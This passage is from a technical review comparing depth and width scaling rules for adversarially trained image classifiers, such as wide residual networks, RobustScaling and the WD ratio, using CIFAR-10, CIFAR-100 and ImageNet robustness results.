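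Their runs may also understate what a good recipe achieves. Their best network scored 60.14%. They rebuilt the recipe from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) for a WRN-70-16 and got 59.92%, while the original paper reported 63.58%. They checked the code and settings carefully but could not close the gap, and they concluded that such methods are sensitive to small details of the setup. This 3.7-point gap is larger than almost any effect of network shape, so comparing networks from different research groups reveals little about depth and width.

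They used WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16 and, like Bartoldson and colleagues, did not vary shape systematically. These networks have depth shares between 0.20 and 0.41, so the return on compute they found applies to wide, fairly shallow networks. The training loss and weight averaging strongly affected robustness when no generated images were used, but adding generated images made those choices matter less and model size matter more.

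### The leading networks in 2026

In April 2026, WRN-94-16 was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, which had no entry published after 2024. The top ten entries all used a wide residual network, some as part of an ensemble. The highest-ranked vision transformer, XCiT-L12, was 44th with 57.58% robust accuracy. The table shows the leading entries that use a single plain wide residual network, with only the best for each shape.

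| Rank | Network | Generated images | Depth share | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 300M | 0.48 | 73.71% |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 300M | 0.62 | 71.59% |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 50M | 0.41 | 70.69% |
| 9 | WRN-28-10 | 20M | 0.29 | 67.73% |

The second entry adds a post-processing step to WRN-94-16. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a more suitable attack lowers this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images ranks first on RobustBench with 42.66%.

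The two newest networks in the table are deeper than the older ones, but they were also trained on more images, so entries from the same paper make better comparisons. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) has entries for three wide residual networks trained with a million generated images. WRN-28-10 scored 60.73%, WRN-70-16 64.20% and WRN-106-16 64.58%. The last two have the same width, but WRN-106-16 has six more blocks per stage, which increased computation by 55% and improved the score by only 0.4 points.

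Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added 3.5 points in that paper and 2.7 points in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, which used 100 million images. The same change added 1.1 points in Huang, Lu and colleagues' 100-epoch TRADES runs, which used no additional images. These results agree with Debenedetti and colleagues' finding that model size matters more when generated images are available, although the training recipes also differ in other ways.

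On ImageNet, other kinds of networks have overtaken wide residual networks. Wang cites Swin-L, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, as examples of successful model scaling. In mid-2024, Swin-L had the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench, at 59.56%. ConvNeXt-L had 58.48%, almost ten points more than the largest of Peng and colleagues' networks. Wang's own transformer, which is much larger, has since scored higher than both.

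ConvNeXt-L has 3, 3, 27 and 3 blocks in its four stages, with 192, 384, 768 and 1,536 channels. Its width-to-depth ratio is 73, far above the 7.5 to 13.5 that Peng and colleagues recommend. But its spatial convolutions filter each channel separately, so the ratio is below 1 if channels are counted per group. The rule is therefore of no use for a network like this. ConvNeXt-L's blocks are, however, concentrated in the third stage, as they also advise.

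### Robustness to noise and masks

A more recent study reports a much larger benefit from model size than from data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing ImageNet classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2-point fall in this rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point fall.

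These figures should not guide the division of an adversarial training budget. The attacks were random perturbations, geometric masks, inserted objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. None used the network's gradients to search for the worst case, and none had a perturbation limit. An ordinary WRN-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, so high accuracy without a worst-case attack does not imply any accuracy under one.

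The trends also combine the effects of several factors. Larger models in the sample tended to have larger training sets (correlation 0.59), and the formula for data does not correct for this. The models also differ in architecture and training method. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale alone.

### Depth and width with plentiful data

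Shrinking the last stage removes weights that may mostly contribute to overfitting when data is scarce. Overfitting is much less of a problem when nearly every image is new, and in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, adding parameters kept improving robustness.

By their second formula, halving the number of parameters at WRN-70-16's size, with the images unchanged, would lower robust accuracy by about 0.9 points if robustness depends on parameter count. If it depends on FLOPs per image instead, a network that keeps its FLOPs would lose nothing. Results from uniform networks do not show which is true, because their parameters and FLOPs rise together. A loss of 0.9 points would explain only part of why RobustResNet-A4's 3.5-point lead over WRN-70-16 disappeared with extra images.

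The formula also converts any gain from a better shape into an equivalent increase in training compute. At budgets between $10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOPs, gaining one point of robust accuracy requires about twice the training compute. Peng and colleagues' revised WRN-70-16 gained 0.38 points with 50 million generated images but used 56% more computation per image. Using 56% more compute to scale up a plain network and its data in the recommended proportions should have gained about 0.6 points.

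Making a network deeper and narrower leaves its parameters and FLOPs unchanged, so neither objection applies directly, but it does increase running time. WRN-82-8 produces 1.6 times as many activations per image as a WRN-34-13 would. If training time rises in proportion, the wider network could see 1.6 times as many images in the same time, which by the formula would add about 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10 without additional data, a deep and narrow shape added roughly half a point to one point at equal FLOPs. Even if that gain holds with plentiful data, the additional images the wider network could see might offset most of it at equal running time.

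## How the rules differ and whether the gains come from scaling

Each rule uses its own units. Tan and Le multiply the dimensions of a baseline network, Huang, Lu and colleagues add the number of blocks to widening factors, Peng and colleagues divide the number of channels by the number of blocks, and Bartoldson and colleagues count parameters and training images. The table puts them in common terms, along with the width rule that Huang, Wang and colleagues used in 2021 to build WRN-34-R.

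| | EfficientNet | 2021 width rule | RobustScaling | WD ratio | Model size and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | Depth, width, image size | Width | Depth and width | Depth and width | Parameters and training images |
| Starting proportions | EfficientNet-B0, from an automated search | 5 blocks per stage, widening factors 10-10-4 | Depth share of 0.7 | Ratio of 7.5 to 13.5 | Ordinary wide residual networks |
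| Split among stages | As in B0 | Blocks 1:1:1, factors 2.5:2.5:1 | Blocks 2:2:1, factors 2:2.5:1 | Free, but the ratio omits the last stage | Uniform |
| Use of extra compute | 28% depth, 29% width, 43% image size | All width | 33% depth, 67% width | The same, if the ratio stays constant | About half parameters, half images |
| Training behind the rule | Ordinary, ImageNet | Plain adversarial, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, CIFAR-10 | Single-step adversarial, ImageNet | TRADES, CIFAR-10 with generated images |
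| Budget held fixed | FLOPs per image | None in the search, parameters in the final test | FLOPs per image | Parameters | Total training FLOPs |

The choice of budget in the last row can affect the resulting rule. Peng and colleagues held parameters fixed in their random search, so the networks with low ratios could add early blocks, which have few parameters but require many FLOPs. In their series of seven networks that traded width for depth, FLOPs rose by about half from the highest ratio to the lowest. Some of the correlation between a low ratio and high robustness could therefore come from the extra computation.

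### How fast depth grows

RobustScaling gives a third of extra compute to depth and two thirds to width. In line with this split, the number of blocks rises from 35 in A1 to 68 in A4, and the sum of the widening factors rises from 15 to 30. The next table compares this split with those of the other rules for an eightfold increase in FLOPs at a fixed image size. The row for Peng and colleagues uses the networks they built for CIFAR, because their rule sets only a range.

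| Rule or family | Depth's share of extra compute | Blocks multiply by | Channels multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 width rule | 0% | 1.00 | 2.83 |
| RobustScaling | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Peng and colleagues' CIFAR networks | 42% | 2.41 | 1.82 |
| EfficientNet's constants | 49% | 2.76 | 1.70 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | 52% | 2.94 | 1.65 |

All three robust rules add depth more slowly than EfficientNet's rule or the standard wide residual networks do. From their smallest to their largest ImageNet network, Peng and colleagues put only about 21% of the added compute into depth.

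RobustScaling differs from EfficientNet's rule mainly in its starting network, which is deeper and splits computation differently among its stages. WRN-A1's last stage uses 6% of the computation, compared with a third in WRN-28-10. Scaling WRN-28-10 by EfficientNet's rule would keep that share at a third at every size, because the rule multiplies every stage by the same amounts.

The evidence for RobustScaling's slower growth of depth is weak. If a network with a depth share of 0.70 at 5 billion FLOPs grew by EfficientNet's constants instead, its share would reach 0.76 at 20 billion. Huang, Lu and colleagues' fitted curves for these two budgets are probably too flat at the top to distinguish 0.70 from 0.76. The curves support starting with a deep network much more strongly than they support any particular way of enlarging it.

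### Converting one robust rule into the other

The two rules for balancing depth and width under adversarial training appear to agree closely. With RobustScaling's stage splits, the ratio of channels to blocks is $16W_3/D_3$ in the first stage and $40W_3/D_3$ in the second. The WD ratio is their average, $28W_3/D_3$. Writing $D_3/W_3$ in terms of the depth share gives

$$\text{WD ratio} \approx 25.5 \times \frac{1-r_D}{r_D}$$

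A depth share of 0.7 corresponds to a ratio of 10.9. Peng and colleagues' range of 7.5 to 13.5 corresponds to depth shares from 0.77 down to 0.65. RobustScaling's value is near the middle of that range. The table compares actual networks on both measures.

| Network | Depth share | WD ratio |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-A1 to WRN-A4 | 0.68 to 0.70 | 10.9 to 11.8 |
| Peng and colleagues' CIFAR networks | 0.57 to 0.64 | 10.6 to 12.6 |
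| WRN-82-8 | 0.62 | 14.8 |
| WRN-94-16 | 0.48 | 25.6 |
| WRN-70-16 | 0.41 | 34.9 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.33 | 48 |
| WRN-34-10 with factors 10-10-4 | 0.38 | 48 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.29 | 60 |
| WRN-34-R | 0.24 | 96 |

Peng and colleagues' CIFAR networks fall short of a 0.7 depth share because they reduce only the depth of the last stage, whereas RobustScaling reduces both its depth and its width. Their version of WRN-28-10 has 14, 16 and 3 blocks, with a widening factor of 8 in every stage.

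The agreement depends on how one counts channels. The 3×3 convolutions in RobustResNet-A1 have 160 and 448 channels in the first two stages, twice as many as in WRN-A1, which gives a ratio of about 22, far above the recommended range. (The published specification lists 80 for the first stage, but every other entry follows the doubled pattern.) These convolutions are divided into eight slices of four groups each, and counting only the channels in one group lowers the ratio to 0.7, far below the range.

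Peng and colleagues' range has the same problem. If they counted only one of two groups in the sampled networks, as in their published ImageNet widths, the range in full channels would be 15 to 27. The formula above converts that to depth shares of 0.49 to 0.63, which excludes 0.7. Both rules still favour networks much deeper and narrower than WRN-28-10, but their close numerical match could be a coincidence.

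The WD ratio also doesn't reflect the benefit of a smaller last stage. WRN-34-10 and its 10-10-4 version have the same ratio, but the 10-10-4 version was 2.2 points more robust under PGD-20. WRN-34-R has the highest ratio in the table, twice that of WRN-46-14, yet it outperforms WRN-46-14 at nearly equal FLOPs.

### Comparisons that change only depth and width

Most of the headline results combine scaling with other changes, so the table separates out the comparisons that isolate depth and width. Gains are in points of robust accuracy, but the attacks and training methods differ between rows.

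| Comparison | Other changes | Matched on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-20 to WRN-46-15 | None | FLOPs, parameters, training time | 1.0 |
| WRN-46-14 to WRN-34-R | None | FLOPs | 0.6 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-A1 | None | FLOPs | About 2 |
| Uniform network with RobustResBlock to RobustResNet-A4 | None | FLOPs | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 to its new depths and widths | Grouped convolutions | Parameters | 3.3 |
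| WRN-28-10 to RobustResNet-A1 | Residual block | FLOPs | 2.8 |
| WRN-28-10 to Peng and colleagues' version | Stem, squeeze-and-excitation, SiLU | Parameters | 0.3 to 3.5 |

The first two rows test different parts of RobustScaling. WRN-46-15 is deeper and narrower than WRN-28-20 but keeps a full-sized last stage. WRN-34-R has a small last stage, but it is shallower and has wider early stages than WRN-46-14. WRN-A1 combines a small last stage with a deep and narrow shape, and its gain of about 2 points is close to the sum of the other two gains. The networks differ too much in size for this comparison to be a proper test, but it suggests that both parts of the rule contribute.

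The fourth row is the main evidence against a general benefit from scaling. Size alone probably does not explain its tiny gain, because the rule added nearly 2 points to networks with the basic block at about the same FLOPs. The gain from scaling seems to depend on the type of block.

### Running time and memory

A trainer might want to hold quantities other than FLOPs and parameters fixed, such as the number of activations. WRN-A1 uses 8% fewer FLOPs than WRN-28-10 by the FLOPs formula, but it produces 4.07 million activations per image, compared with 2.29 million. Its first stage alone produces as many activations as all of WRN-28-10.

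If running time depends only on arithmetic and on moving activations through memory, the ratio of two networks' running times should lie between their FLOP ratio and their activation ratio. The table gives these limits, calculated from the layouts.

| Networks compared | FLOPs ratio | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| WRN-A1 and WRN-28-10 | 0.92 | 1.77 |
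| WRN-A1 and the 10-10-4 network | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| WRN-A4 and WRN-70-16 | 1.02 | 1.58 |
| Peng and colleagues' version of WRN-28-10 and the original | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| RobustResNet-A1 and WRN-28-10 | 0.98 | 7.1 |

Only the first pair has measured running times, which *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports as roughly equal. WRN-46-15 therefore took little or no extra time despite having 31% more activations, and its advantage in robustness holds at roughly equal running time.

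That result may not apply to WRN-A1, which performs only about 1,300 multiply-adds per activation. The two timed networks are very wide and perform about 3,700 and 4,900. Moving activations through memory is therefore more likely to limit WRN-A1's speed. The papers on RobustScaling and the WD ratio give no training times, so the actual slowdown is unknown.

A worst-case estimate is still possible if we assume that running time depends only on activations. WRN-A1 scores roughly 54.8% under CW-40 if it matches WRN-34-R, as Huang, Lu and colleagues report. WRN-34-12 produces fewer activations than WRN-A1 and scores 53.53%, while WRN-46-14 produces 38% more and scores 54.19%, so a uniform network with the same number of activations as WRN-A1 would score about 53.8%. WRN-A1's lead would fall from about 1.6 points at equal FLOPs to 1 point.

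The advantage over the 10-10-4 network is less certain. Widening that network by half gives it almost as many activations as WRN-A1, and in the 2021 experiments this raised its robust accuracy by 0.3 points. At equal FLOPs, a deep and narrow shape had added an estimated 0.5 to 1 point. In the worst case, subtracting the full 0.3 points would leave a gain of 0.2 to 0.7 points.

Whether RobustResNet-A1 is more robust than WRN-70-16 depends on the training recipe. With 100 epochs of TRADES, RobustResNet-A1 is 1.6 points more robust under AutoAttack. WRN-70-16 leads by 0.7 points with the 400-epoch recipe and by 2.2 points with extra images. RobustResNet-A1 produces 1.6 times as many activations, but WRN-70-16 needs more than seven times the FLOPs, so WRN-70-16 would be the better choice at equal running time only if activations largely determined speed.

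The scaled networks also have about half the parameters of WRN-28-10, so they take less space to store, but they probably need more memory to train because training stores layer outputs for the backward pass. At Huang, Lu and colleagues' batch size of 128 and four bytes per number, the convolution outputs take about 1.2 GB for WRN-28-10, 2.1 GB for WRN-A1 and 8.3 GB for RobustResNet-A1. WRN-A1 has about 20 million fewer parameters than WRN-28-10, which saves only 0.24 GB, even counting a gradient and a momentum value for each weight.

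### Clean accuracy in the same experiments

If the recommended depths and widths also improved clean accuracy, they might be better designs for image classification in general, with no special connection to adversarial robustness. All three groups that proposed the robust rules report clean accuracy, but only for adversarially trained networks.

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. This ratio helps show how much of a gain in robust accuracy comes from resistance to the attack rather than from higher clean accuracy. Each row of the table compares two networks under the same attack, with depth and width as the only or main difference between them.

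| Change | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 to factors 10-10-4 | CIFAR-10 | −0.10 | +2.24 | 59.7% to 62.4% |
| WRN-34-10 to blocks 7-7-1 | CIFAR-10 | −0.05 | +1.54 | 59.1% to 60.9% |
| WRN-46-14 to WRN-34-R | CIFAR-10 | +0.58 | +0.60 | 61.8% to 62.0% |
| WRN-46-14 to WRN-34-R | CIFAR-100 | +2.00 | +0.03 | 46.3% to 44.8% |
| Uniform network with RobustResBlock to A4 | CIFAR-10 | +0.55 | +0.12 | 66.8% to 66.5% |
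| Uniform network with RobustResBlock to A4 | CIFAR-100 | +1.44 | +0.13 | 49.7% to 48.7% |
| ResNet-50 with a narrower last stage, enlarged | ImageNet | +1.18 | +0.66 | 55.0% to 55.0% |
| ResNet-50 to Peng and colleagues' depths and widths | ImageNet | +1.80 | +3.28 | 54.6% to 58.5% |

In the first two rows, shrinking the last stage improved robustness without improving clean accuracy. Narrowing the last stage had a similar effect on the three other CIFAR-10 architectures that Huang, Wang and colleagues tested, raising robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.4 to 0.8 points and lowering clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8. These results suggest that the benefit is specific to robustness.

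In the next four rows, clean accuracy gained about as much as robust accuracy, or more. At 39 billion FLOPs, RobustScaling barely improved the robustness of networks with the new block, but it raised their clean accuracy by 0.55 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.44 on CIFAR-100. At that size, the rule seems more useful for improving clean accuracy or saving parameters than for improving robustness.

Part of the explanation may be that shrinking the last stage mainly improves robustness, while adding capacity earlier mainly improves clean accuracy. In the 10-10-4 network, the smaller last stage had already provided most of the robustness. When Huang, Wang and colleagues doubled all the network's widths, clean accuracy rose from 87.00% to 88.12%, but robust accuracy rose by only 0.36 points.

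The training method complicates this reading, because the first two rows use plain adversarial training and the next four use TRADES. Raising the weight that TRADES puts on robustness might turn some of the clean-accuracy gain into robust accuracy, but Huang, Lu and colleagues used the same weight for every network.

### Shapes designed for clean accuracy

Another way to look for a robustness-specific effect is to adversarially train networks designed for ordinary training. Peng and colleagues did this on ImageNet with RegNets, whose designers chose their depths and widths for clean accuracy. The number in a RegNet's name gives its FLOPs in billions. All the networks below use the same fast adversarial training, and the attack is PGD-10 at 4/255.

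| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 4.1G | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| RegNetX-3.2GF | 15M | 3.2G | 57.26% | 33.85% |
| ResNet-50 with new depths, widths and stem | 26M | Just under 7G | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| ResNet-101 | 45M | 7.8G | 58.04% | 33.90% |
| RegNetX-8GF | 40M | 8G | 60.26% | 36.89% |

The smaller RegNetX beats ResNet-50 by 3.4 points of robust accuracy, with fewer parameters and FLOPs. Its stem probably accounts for much of the gain. RegNets delay the second halving of the image's resolution, and that change alone added 2.5 points to ResNet-50.

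The fairest comparison is therefore with Peng and colleagues' network after they changed its shape and stem but before they added squeeze-and-excitation and SiLU. That network scored 34.90%. Interpolating between the two RegNetX results on a log scale gives about 36.3% for a RegNetX with the same FLOPs and about 35.5% for one with the same number of parameters, both higher. The depths and widths that Peng and colleagues chose for robustness seem no better than ones chosen for clean accuracy, although the widths of the convolution groups may also affect the result.

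EfficientNet-B5 did not do as well, scoring 33.26% with 30 million parameters, although it uses SiLU and squeeze-and-excitation. Peng and colleagues' finished network, which also has both, scored 39.65%. Designing a network for clean accuracy is evidently not enough to make it robust. However, EfficientNet-B5's clean accuracy was also low, at 55.90%, so the training recipe may not have suited it.

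Research on ordinary training has also favoured a deep third stage. Peng and colleagues note that ConvNeXt's designers improved clean accuracy by giving that stage a larger share of the blocks, although ConvNeXt does not cut the last stage to a single block.

### Overfitting as a common cause

Adversarial training may favor depth because of overfitting. Bello and colleagues suspected that overfitting also explains why long runs of ordinary training favor depth, and they warn that FLOPs do not predict accuracy well when data is limited. The CIFAR studies behind the robust rules trained networks for about 100 epochs on only 50,000 images, so overfitting was likely.

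The 2021 results allow a partial test of this explanation. Adversarially trained networks often reach their best robust accuracy partway through training and then get worse, which researchers call robust overfitting. Huang, Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the best and last checkpoints. The table shows how many points of AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 each network lost between the two, and WRN-34-R's lead at each.

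| Training method | Loss, WRN-34-12 | Loss, WRN-34-R | Lead at best checkpoint | Lead at last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 3.12 | 3.28 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| TRADES | 3.35 | 2.56 | 1.63 | 2.42 |
| MART | 3.53 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 2.22 |
| RST with 500,000 extra images | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

With TRADES and MART, the network with the small last stage overfits less, and its lead grows as training continues. With extra images, neither network overfits, and the lead is smaller. Both findings support the explanation. The results from plain adversarial training do not fit it, because WRN-34-R loses slightly more robustness than WRN-34-12 between the two checkpoints but is more robust at both.

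Overfitting probably does not explain all of the advantage of a deep and narrow shape either, because WRN-46-15 kept about two thirds of its lead over WRN-28-20 when both had additional training data.
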